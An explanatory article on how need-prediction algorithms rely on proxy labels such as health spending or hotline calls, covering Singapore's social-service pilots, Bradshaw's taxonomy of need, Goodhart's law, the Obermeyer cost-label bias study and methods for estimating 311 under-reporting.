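# Measured need and actual need: how AI systems come to optimise a proxy for human welfare

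## What need-prediction systems measure, and what need is

A need-prediction system is software that scores people, households or areas by expected need, so that a government or health service can direct help to them. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, welfare ministries to pick households for cash transfers, and child-protection agencies to decide which family a social worker should look at first. Actual need is what a person lacks that help could supply, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Nobody can observe actual need directly, but agencies have records of other things, such as diagnoses, payments, phone calls and school attendance. The software uses these records to compute a number, the measured need, and staff act on it. Measured need rests on a proxy, which is an observable quantity that stands for one nobody can observe.

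### From medical records to a screening appointment

Singapore's Ministry of Health plans to give primary care doctors a tool called ACE-AI. According to CNA's *Singapore to launch AI tool to flag high-risk patients for heart screening*, the national health-technology agency Synapxe built it to find patients likely to develop diabetes or hyperlipidaemia (raised fats or cholesterol in the blood). It is a good first example because the stakes are modest and every stage is easy to see.

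The system makes its prediction from features, which here are a patient's age, medical history and similar records. The developers also choose a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. From CNA's account, the label here appears to be a diagnosis of one or both conditions within three years. During training, an algorithm goes through past patients whose later diagnoses are on file and adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions come close to the recorded diagnoses. The trained model then scores current patients. Somebody sets a cut-off, the score above which the service offers help, usually based on how many people it can take. Patients whom ACE-AI flags as high risk have more than a 75% chance of a diagnosis within three years, and they move from a heart screening every three years to a subsidised one every year. Doctors see the risk status in their own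 records system and may ignore it, though the ministry will track uptake.

The 75% figure implies that fewer than a quarter of the flagged patients should go three years without a diagnosis. If a diagnosis is a fair stand-in for need, that share is the inclusion error, the share of people selected who are not in need. The figure does not measure the exclusion error, the share of people in need whom the system misses, and a tool can do badly on both. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Staff can trade one error against the other by moving the cut-off, but they cannot eliminate both that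 way.

Of all these choices, the label matters most. Let X be a person's features, Y the label and N actual need. Under standard training methods, the score approaches E[Y | X], the average label among people with those features. The calculation does not use N. The label bias, b(X) = E[Y | X] − E[N | X], is the systematic error between the label and the outcome it stands for. A perfect model therefore outputs E[N | X] + b(X). More data and better algorithms bring the score closer to E[Y | X] but do not change b(X).

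Suppose two patients each have an 80% chance of developing diabetes within three years. The first sees a doctor often, and if she develops the disease, there is a 95% chance that her doctor finds it in that time. The second rarely sees a doctor, and for him the chance is 50%. Their chances of being diagnosed are therefore 76% and 40%. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly, with a cut-off at 75%, would send the first patient for yearly screening and leave out the second, who is just as likely to be ill and less likely to find out otherwise. This can happen whenever the model's inputs reveal how often a person sees a doctor, as a medical history does. An accuracy test would not catch the problem, because it compares predictions with labels. If the second patient is never diagnosed, the model's low score for him counts as correct. Liu and colleagues observe that developers benchmark most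 of these systems for predictive accuracy, without requiring them to improve outcomes for the people they score.

Officials were using proxies for need well before anyone trained a model on them. Liu and colleagues point to the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the manual rules and priority categories that an agency would use if it had no model. In one housing voucher study they discuss, those categories reflected a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, ties to the local community, and health.

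### Bradshaw's four kinds of need

In *Taxonomy of social need* (1972), Jonathan Bradshaw complained that it was often unclear what British administrators and researchers meant when they called someone needy. He found four definitions in use. Normative need is what an expert or official judges a person to lack by some standard, such as a nutritional minimum. Felt need is what people say they want when asked. Expressed need is felt need that people act on, by applying or joining a queue. People have comparative need when they don't receive a service that others with the same characteristics receive.

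Bradshaw's worked example is council housing for the elderly. A widow whose flat has no bathroom has a normative need, because the flat falls below the council's own standard. She also has a felt need, because she would like to move, and a comparative need, because current council tenants came from flats like hers. But she has never applied, so she has no expressed need. Bradshaw writes her case as + + − +, in the order normative, felt, expressed, comparative, and lists reasons why someone like her might not ask: stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures, or not knowing that the service exists. A system that measures need by the waiting list gives her a score of zero. It also omits her neighbour, whose flat meets the standard but who would like to live elsewhere, and whose case is − + − −. Bradshaw did not think that any one of the four was the real need. He wanted the policymaker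 to see how many people fell under each combination and then say openly which ones the council would house. He suggested that a council short of homes might put people like the widow first.

Bradshaw's description of comparative need is close to a description of a trained model. If person X receives a service because he has characteristics A to N, and person Z has the same characteristics but no service, then Z is in need. Some local health authorities of the time already worked this way, keeping risk registers of babies on the basis of forceps delivery, birth trauma or an older mother. Bradshaw saw two weaknesses in the method, and a model whose label is past receipt of a service has both. The first is that somebody has to decide which characteristics matter. The second is that the method takes current provision as its standard, though that provision may be too low or badly targeted. In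 his housing example, the comparative measure comes out very close to the normative one because the council chose the existing tenants by its own norms.

The records that feed need-prediction systems fall under these headings unevenly.

| Data source | Kind of need | Who or what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline call, application, place on a waiting list | Expressed | People who never ask |
| Survey answer about wanting help | Felt | People who do not know of the service, or hesitate to admit a loss of independence |
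| Doctor's diagnosis, housing inspector's report | Normative | People whom no expert has seen, and anything the standard ignores |
| Resemblance to people already receiving a service | Comparative | Needs that the service has never met |
| Purchase, phone record, night's sleep, heart rate | None, until someone interprets it | Depends on the interpretation |

The last row covers much of the newer data. The Straits Times' *MSF explores using tech to keep closer watch on abused children* reports a tender of 6 July 2026 from Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development (MSF) for technology to monitor children who have returned to their parents after abuse. It would alert trusted adults to signs of danger such as sounds of hitting or a raised heart rate. A child's heart rate also rises with fever or active play, and in a trained system the labels determine which readings count as signs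 of need. If developers train on social workers' assessments, heart rate becomes evidence of normative need. If they train on what children say in interviews, it becomes evidence of felt need, and if they train on calls for help, it becomes evidence of expressed need. Data from the same sensor could therefore lead to quite different scores for the same child.

### What the help is for

All four kinds of need raise the older question of what it is for a life to go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a dispute over whether "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". Brian Barry thought so, and concluded that only the ends, the Ys, matter morally. David Wiggins replied that for basic needs the end, avoiding harm, is already part of what the word means. On either view somebody has to say what counts as harm or as doing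 well. Philosophers have given three main accounts of wellbeing: pleasant experience, getting what one prefers, and having certain goods (such as health, knowledge and friendship) whether or not one wants them. The choice of account changes what counts as an error. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between a bigger library and exercise equipment, and who prefer the library. If wellbeing is getting what one prefers, a system that gives them the equipment has made a mistake. If it is having certain goods, and health ranks first, giving them the library is the mistake. If it is pleasant experience, the answer depends on which they would enjoy more. Any error rate for a need score therefore assumes one of these accounts, and survey measures of wellbeing involve the same choice.

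### Goodhart's law and two ways for a proxy to fail

All of the problems above could affect a score that nobody ever used. Using the score can add another, usually called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, Goodhart expected "any observed statistical regularity" to "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is supposed to monitor. Campbell probably made the point first. Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* reports Jeff Rodamar's argument that versions of Campbell's law date to 1969. The wording that most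 people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* records.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make slightly different claims. Goodhart's regularity can break down without anybody cheating, because it held only while policymakers weren't trying to use it. Campbell expected dishonesty, and damage to the underlying work as well as to the figure. Strathern's version covers both cases and is more absolute than Goodhart's, which includes the qualifier "tend to".

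None of the three covers a proxy that was wrong from the start. Bradshaw called the housing waiting list "the easiest measure of need to obtain and the most inadequate", for reasons unrelated to targets. The list kept the names of people who had since found somewhere to live. It could also leave out people who failed a residence rule, most owner-occupiers, and anyone who had refused a first offer. The US health-cost algorithm also started with a flawed proxy, because it predicted spending when the aim was to find illness.

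Other proxies begin as reasonable guides and get worse under optimisation pressure, which is how hard the system or the people it judges try to raise the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that can improve a system until its users push it so far that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Formal results on Goodhart's law give precise conditions for this. The same could happen with a waiting list. If a council hands out flats strictly by time on the list, sensible people will put their names down years before they need to move, and the length of a wait will become a worse guide to how badly someone is housed.

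An agency can catch the first failure before launch by comparing the label with a better measure of need in a sample of people. This check cannot catch the second, because the behaviour that makes the proxy unreliable has not happened yet. The second failure can also recur after the agency has fixed the first by adopting a better label.

### Singapore's plan to find need early

On 2 July 2026 MSF announced that it would set aside S$15 million over three years (about US$11.7 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore to invest 12 mln USD in social tech pilots*, 2026) to pilot emerging technology in social services. The fund is for technology projects in general, but the first of the ministry's three focus areas is prevention, using data to identify emerging needs early enough to act on them. Masagos Zulkifli (2026), in *Speech by Minister Masagos Zulkifli at the Inaugural MSF Partners Conference*,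 described "an anticipatory social service ecosystem" that reaches families before their troubles take root, and promised professional oversight and explainable outputs. Two technology companies, NCS and ST Engineering, will develop and test tools with social service agencies. MSF describes this as early-stage experimentation, so there are no results to judge.

The ambition has grown over the past decade. Verhulst, Zahuranec and Young (2019) wrote *Identifying Citizens' Needs by Combining AI and CI* for a Dubai government centre that wanted to learn about expectations its surveys were missing. Their first case study still began by asking people. In early 2017 the US State Department asked on a website how to improve passport applications, collected almost 1,000 answers, and used software to group them. This measured felt need. An anticipatory service wants to act before a family has asked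 for anything, and perhaps before it has noticed a problem, so the service can't wait for expressed need. It has to rely on expert judgement, resemblance to past cases, or a forecast of some event that will later be recorded, which makes the choice of label very important.

The Straits Times' *New MSF unit analyses data from police, CNB and other agencies* gives early results from a separate MSF project, the SAFER unit, which MSF officially launched on 22 September 2026. The unit runs a risk algorithm over police, drug, helpline and preschool records on families with child-protection concerns and children under seven. In its first two months it flagged about 600 cases. Staff reviewed them and passed 70 to child-protection teams. One of those 70 was new to the authorities, so the unit has so far mostly found new facts about families already on file. In one family, both parents had been arrested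 for drug offences and had not told the centre supporting them, and the visiting case worker had noticed nothing wrong. Finding this out was a real gain, and records of expressed need would have missed it, because the parents kept quiet and small children can hardly report harm themselves. The 530 or so cases that staff did not pass on are not all errors, because a reviewer may decide that existing support is enough. The counts also leave out children who appear in no agency's records.

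MSF also says that SAFER would have flagged Megan Khung, a four-year-old who died of abuse in 2020, when she was withdrawn from preschool about five months before her death. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ministry built the unit in response to her case, and almost any system designed around a particular death will flag that death in hindsight. It would be more useful to know how many other preschool withdrawals the same rule would have flagged in those months, and how many of those children were in danger.

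## Predicting health spending instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes get a dedicated nursing team, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these products and found that it ranked patients by how much they were likely to cost. Outsiders rarely get to examine proprietary software this closely. The researchers had the model's inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' later health records, so they could trace the error to its source as well as measure it.

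### Equal scores, unequal illness

The patients came from the primary care practices of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. There were 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, and their average age was 51. Most had commercial insurance, and the rest were on Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

The features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who looked at some background data and considered whether to enrol them.

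The researchers used the hospital's electronic health records to measure how ill these people were. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions during the year that the score covered. They also collected blood pressure readings and laboratory results for diabetes, cholesterol, kidney failure and anaemia. The programme could have distorted the comparison by making some high scorers healthier, but the researchers tested for this and ruled out a large effect.

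Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, that was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical studies, gaps of that size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

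### What the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% means

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result comes from a simulation using the 97th-percentile cut-off, above which the hospital identified patients automatically. The researchers compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

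The swaps don't show what better software would do, because they relied on patients' actual health in the year the score was predicting, which no model would have in advance. They also only replaced White patients with sicker Black patients, never with sicker White ones. The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training their own models and testing them on a third of the data, which they had held back. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic conditions.

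The paper's abstract also describes the 46.5% as a share of patients "receiving additional help", which is slightly imprecise because the hospital enrolled only 1.3% of the sample and doctors had a say in who got in. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is small enough to be chance, so even this may overstate the doctors' effect.

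### Cost as illness times a price

Black patients at this hospital had more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 1.90 against 1.20, and their care cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so their higher average cost does not mean that a cost-based score would favour them.

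A simple model of this is:

recorded cost = illness × spending per unit of illness

Suppose the health system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on one group and $700 on another, and the software predicts cost perfectly. With a cut-off of $7,000, a member of the first group qualifies at illness 7 and a member of the second only at illness 10. Someone in the second group with illness 9 has a predicted cost of $6,300 and does not qualify, although she is sicker than some of the people who do. These amounts are invented, but their ratio is realistic. Dividing average cost by average number of conditions gives about $6,280 for White patients at the hospital and $4,440 for Black patients, which is 71% as much. This calculation is crude because some costs are unrelated to chronic illness. The real gap in illness at the 97th percentile was 26%, compared with 43% in the example.

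Calculating the label bias, or gap between label and need, requires putting cost and illness on the same scale. If the two groups are equally large and equally ill, average spending is $850 per unit of illness, so dividing cost by 850 turns it into an estimate of illness. A person with illness 10 then has a label of 11.8 in the first group and 8.2 in the second, a bias of about 1.8 in either direction. For a person with illness 2, the bias is only about 0.35. The error is therefore largest for the very ill, whom the programme is supposed to find.

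Lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending, since everyone in the study was insured. Distance, transport, inflexible jobs and child care can all keep an insured person from seeing a doctor. Trust also matters. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. In the spending data, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if treatment often came late. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) added that the same reasoning applies to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and to anyone else who gets less care than they need.

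### Why accuracy checks passed

Auditors usually test such a score for bias by checking whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome, whatever their group. This software did well on that test when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who looked only at cost would have found gaps of 3% or 4%.

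In the two-price example, a score that passes this test must fail the test that matters, which is whether members of both groups with the same score are equally ill. If members of both groups with a given score go on to cost $7,000, one group has illness 7 at that score and the other has illness 10. The groups can't match on both cost and illness as long as the health system spends different amounts on equally ill people, so a developer who improves the match on cost may be making the match on illness worse.

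Comparing the score with illness can also hide errors if researchers check only the overall average. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the original researchers had released because the real records are confidential. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. They then grouped patients by similarity in the characteristics that predict illness, using one part of the data to form the groups and another to test them. The score understated illness in the sickest groups, which held about a third of the records, and overstated it in the rest, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

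Black patients were over-represented in that third, so some of the racial gap arose because the score understated illness for very sick people of both races. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients within the same group. Only this second part fits the two-price model directly. The first part suggests that correcting for race alone would leave many seriously ill White patients with scores that are too low.

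### The case for cost, and how well it holds up

There were sensible reasons to predict cost. Insurers record every payment, so the data are complete and cheap. Sick people cost more to treat. The programmes exist partly to save money, and it seems natural to look for savings among the patients who will cost the most. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

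Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three models on the same patients, each with a different label. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of the whole population's costs and illness, and how many of them were Black. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
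|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on total cost seems to have performed worse than the researchers suggest. They describe the three models as performing similarly, apart from the racial make-up of the top group, but the patients selected by the cost model had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, against 14.8% for the model trained on those conditions. The cost model therefore found nearly 30% less illness with the same number of places. Cost and illness rise together across the population, but that helps little when there are places for only 3% of patients.

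Wanting to save money doesn't justify predicting total cost either. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and home help. A manager who wants savings should therefore focus on avoidable cost. On that measure, the total-cost label did worse than the avoidable-cost label and only half a percentage point better than the chronic-conditions label, which doesn't measure spending. Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest need gain most from the help, an assumption that trials of care programmes for high-cost patients have examined directly.

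The most practical argument for predicting cost is that cost data are available, but it was weak in this case because the developers already had diagnoses among their features. Total cost is still a sensible label for an insurer that wants to forecast its own bills.

### Relabelling with the manufacturer

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. The company calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

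The two teams then kept the same sample, features and training procedure, but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. They did not have to add race to the model or use any special fairness technique.

This is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about the effect on patients' lives, because the teams re-scored existing records and nobody received different care. They also judged the new label by chronic conditions, and the label was itself partly based on health, so some improvement on that measure was likely. A fuller test of validity would use signs of illness that were not used to build the label.

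### When an extra feature makes the score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that when a label is biased, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the thing the label stands for. Developers therefore risk doing harm when they include every feature they have, which they often do on the theory that a useless one is harmless.

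The two-price example shows how. Two patients, one from each group, both have illness 10. A model given only their illness predicts $8,500 for both, the average of $10,000 and $7,000, so both qualify if the cut-off is $8,000. If the model is also given their past spending, which shows who belongs to the expensive group, it correctly predicts $10,000 and $7,000, and the patient predicted to spend $7,000 no longer qualifies. In the same way, a model can reproduce a racial gap without having race as a feature.

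For the general result, let X be the features already in the model, Z the new one, Y the label and N actual need on the same scale as the label. Write G for the amount by which Z reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y. Write C for the average covariance between the larger model's score and N among people with the same X, which is positive if the new information moves scores towards need and negative if it moves them away. Then:

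change in mean squared error on N = G − 2C

G is never negative. If C is zero or negative, adding Z makes the score a worse guide to need, provided it changes the score at all. For a single feature that enters the model linearly, this happens when, among people with the same X, Z is unrelated to need or its correlations with need and with the label have opposite signs. The formula implies that Z also makes the score worse when both correlations are positive but its covariance with need is less than half its covariance with the label. If the label differs from need only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and more features generally help.

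A feature can plausibly predict the measured outcome and the actual one with opposite signs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offences to build up a given record where there are more police, so he has probably committed fewer crimes and may be less likely to commit another. Something similar could happen with two patients who have the same recorded diagnoses, one of whom sees doctors often. That patient will probably cost more next year, but the other may be sicker, because doctors have had fewer chances to find anything wrong with him.

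They also tested the idea on the synthetic hospital data, with future cost as the label throughout. One model used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, at every programme size they tried. It also selected more Black patients. Dropping features is a partial remedy for a developer who has to use cost as the label. But C depends on actual need, so the developer has to measure need in at least a sample of patients or make assumptions about it.

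### Causal accounts of label bias

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) describe the same problem with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, such as from illness to spending. They call a label like spending unbiased if a person's group is linked to it only through illness, so that two equally ill people have the same expected spending whatever their race. In the US, race also affects spending through access to care, which makes spending a biased label even though illness causes it.

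Some proxies come before the need, as when a lost job stands for later hardship. The test for bias is then reversed, and the proxy is unbiased if people who have lost a job are equally likely to face hardship in every group. It fails this test if one group has savings to fall back on and another doesn't.

As the diagrams help show, an auditor can use a second, better proxy to check whether patients with the same score are equally healthy. Suppose the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased effect of health. If Black and White patients with the same score have different numbers of conditions, their underlying health must differ too. Equal numbers would be weaker evidence that their health is the same, because the proxy might be too noisy to reveal a difference.

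Mhasawade and colleagues also tested adding race to a cost model, a repair that might tempt an auditor who trusted cost. When they trained the model without race on the synthetic hospital data, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race evened out the costs at the 55th percentile, the cut-off for referral to a doctor, but widened the gap in chronic conditions. This fits the theorem on extra features, since race predicted spending and illness in opposite directions. With an unbiased label, including race could have made the score fairer.

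All of this depends on knowing that at least one proxy is unbiased, and the data alone cannot establish that. Chronic conditions are a much better proxy than cost, but a doctor still has to diagnose them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis caused by poor care among the common sources of bias in medical data. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the true gap at the hospital was larger than 26%. The blood tests are reassuring on this point because they don't rely on a doctor's diagnosis, but only patients who were tested have results.

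### Cost labels still in use

Outsiders can't easily tell how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost, because the products are proprietary. The most direct account comes from a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, published by the US Government Publishing Office as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, identified Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, as the developer of the 2019 software. Obermeyer told him that no company selling such products had publicly disavowed them, and that he had seen no evidence that the products had been withdrawn. He didn't know whether Optum was selling the original version or the one he had helped to rebuild.

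Obermeyer was vague about how many of the biased algorithms were still in use, telling the senators "some" but writing "many" in his statement. Wyden suggested that 100 million patients might still be affected, and Obermeyer neither confirmed nor disputed the number. Obermeyer also complained that many developers advertise their cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and he wanted public programmes to pay only for products that state what they predict.

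Cost labels seem likely to remain common, but the newer evidence is indirect and does not show how common. Modenesi and colleagues (2026) still rely on the 2019 estimate that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, which covers all such tools, whatever their labels. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, Bacaj (2026) writes that many methods of ranking patients still emphasise past use of care, but she is an executive at a company that sells care-management services, so she has a commercial reason to criticise existing methods. Past use is also a feature, and a model could use it to predict either cost or illness.

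## Hotline calls count reports, not problems

Many North American cities run a 311 hotline for potholes, fallen trees, cold flats and other non-emergencies. New York's receives over 3 million reports a year. In Bradshaw's terms, these calls are expressed need. The number of calls depends on how many problems there are and on the reporting rate, which is how quickly or how often people report a problem that exists. Similarly, what a hospital spends on a patient depends on how ill she is and on how much the health system spends on people that ill.

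Liu and Garg give a small example of the difficulty in *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing*. If residents report each incident twice in a district with ten incidents, and four times in a district with five, the city gets twenty calls from each district.

Merging calls about the same incident doesn't solve this, because the city still misses incidents that nobody reports. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove the point with a simple model. Suppose residents report an incident an average of λ times a day for the T days it lasts. The chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − e^(−λT). If incidents last 20 days, a district with 100 incidents and a reporting rate of 0.05 a day will have about 63 on file. A district with 64 incidents and a rate of 0.2 a day will also have about 63. From these counts, the city can't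 tell that the first district has over 50% more incidents.

### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

Liu and colleagues get around this by using the duplicate calls. The first report proves that an incident exists and gives a time when it certainly existed. From then on, the researchers count further reports about the same incident. They stop counting when the agency inspects or works on the problem, or after 100 days if it has done neither. Then they add up the duplicates for all incidents of one type and divide by the total time they observed:

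reporting rate = duplicate reports ÷ incident-days observed after first reports

Suppose researchers observe 100 fallen branches for ten days each, a total of 1,000 incident-days. If they count 50 duplicate reports, the reporting rate is 0.05 per branch per day and the average wait for a report is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 days. If they count 200, the rate is 0.2 and the average wait is 5 days. When reports arrive at a constant rate, the chance of a call tomorrow doesn't depend on how long the branch has been lying there, so the average wait between a branch falling and the first call equals the average wait between calls. The researchers can therefore estimate the delay before the first call without knowing how many branches fell or when.

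The count has to exclude the first report of each incident. Every incident in the data has one, since the city would not otherwise know about it. Including the 100 first reports in the example would raise the count from 50 to 150 and cut the estimated delay from 20 days to less than 7.

The rule for when to stop counting also matters. Liu and colleagues prove that the formula still works if inspectors come sooner when several people have called. It fails if the stopping time depends on reports that have yet to arrive. For example, a researcher who always stopped just before the second report would find no duplicates.

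New York's data show why report counts must be divided by time. Brooklyn had the most reports per tree incident, an average of 1.67, and Manhattan had the fewest, at 1.12. But among inspected incidents, the median wait for an inspection was 2.25 days in Manhattan and 8.68 days in Brooklyn, so people in Manhattan had much less time to file duplicate reports. After the researchers adjusted for time and incident type, Manhattan had the highest reporting rate of the five boroughs and Brooklyn had the lowest.

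### What the method assumes

The main assumption is that people report the same incident independently and at a steady rate. This is plausible for a tree blocking a pavement, which many strangers walk past, but less so for bed bugs in a flat, where potential callers are likely to talk to each other first. The agency also has to record which calls are duplicates. New York's parks department does so only for requests that it inspects, which were 63% of the total. The researchers used anonymised caller details from the department to remove some of the repeat calls by the same person.

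Some incidents never attract a second call, perhaps because they are personal requests or because an official has put up a sign saying that the city knows. The researchers' main model puts 66% of incidents in this group and estimates delays from the reporting rate among the rest. Liu and colleagues found similar differences between places and types of incident without separating out this group, so those differences are probably more reliable than the estimated delays in days.

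The data also include only incidents that somebody reported. If some broken branches are much harder to see than others, the data will over-represent the visible ones, and the estimated delay will be too short for the rest.

### Street trees in New York and public works in Chicago

For the New York analysis, researchers reduced 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020 to 81,638 usable incidents. The estimated delay before the first report was about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan for problems that inspectors rated equally serious.

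| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported dangerous problems much faster than obscure ones. They also reported faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents. Each association was modest. For example, the reporting rate was about 6% higher where the White share of the population was one standard deviation higher. The differences between places were larger. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported incidents at three times the rate of residents of Queens.

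Reporting delays add to delays within the agency. In Manhattan, the city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of the estimated time of the incident, compared with 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, by contrast, residents reported such incidents quickly but the city was slow to resolve them.

The researchers could test the method using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method therefore seems good at estimating average delays for a type of problem in an area, but poor at estimating how long a single tree has been down. The test gives no evidence about trees that nobody reported.

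In Chicago, the researchers used 949,352 requests to the transport and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022. Residents there also reported urgent problems fastest, and open fire hydrants fastest of all. Reporting was again faster in denser areas and slower in areas with a larger Black population, but some other social patterns differed from New York's.

### Calls, surveys and street conditions in Kansas City

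Another way to separate problems from callers is to inspect the problems directly. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, did this with street complaints in Kansas City, Missouri. City staff had inspected 29,884 stretches of street and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers divided the city into squares 500 metres across and estimated how many complaints each square should produce, given its street scores, length of street and number of properties. They then compared these estimates with the actual number of complaints from 2014 to 2017. Residents complained more than expected in 583 squares and less than expected in 407.

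The under-reporting squares had a median household income of $35,626, compared with $76,768 in the others, and their population was 55% Black, compared with 11%. Their streets were also worse, with an average score of either 48 or 43 (the paper gives both), compared with 68. The method creates part of the gap in street scores, because worse streets raise a square's expected number of complaints and so make it more likely to fall short.

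The city's satisfaction survey is better evidence, because the researchers didn't use it to sort the squares. Residents of the under-reporting squares were less satisfied with street maintenance, rating it 2.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.91 in the over-reporting squares.

Residents of poorer areas did use the hotline, mainly to report problems with public safety and the condition of properties. The share of calls about property conditions fell as income rose. Kontokosta and Hong think people with serious problems call about those and put up with minor ones such as potholes.

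The researchers also calculated how 1,665 pothole repairs would be spread across the city under different rules. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 repairs if they followed calls, 543 if they followed the street scores, and 626 if they followed calls adjusted for under-reporting. Kontokosta and Hong prefer the adjusted calls, partly because inspecting every street is slow and expensive. But if the street scores are a good measure of need, the adjustment gives the poorest areas more than their share.

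The city's actual repairs did not closely match any of these patterns. It fixed fewer potholes per mile in the richest quarter than in the poorest, and most in the two middle quarters. The typical time from complaint to repair was four days in both under-reporting and over-reporting areas, so the city doesn't seem to have responded more slowly to people in poor neighbourhoods once they had called.

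### What silence means

New York's largest category of 311 complaint is a lack of heat or hot water. This problem is private, so duplicate complaints are a less reliable guide, and the city has no survey of boilers to compare with the calls. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead tried to work out how likely it was that a building with no complaints had a problem anyway.

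Let π be the chance of a problem before anyone has called, and r the chance that at least one person calls if there is a problem. If nobody calls without a real problem, then:

chance of a problem, given no calls = π(1 − r) ÷ [π(1 − r) + 1 − π]

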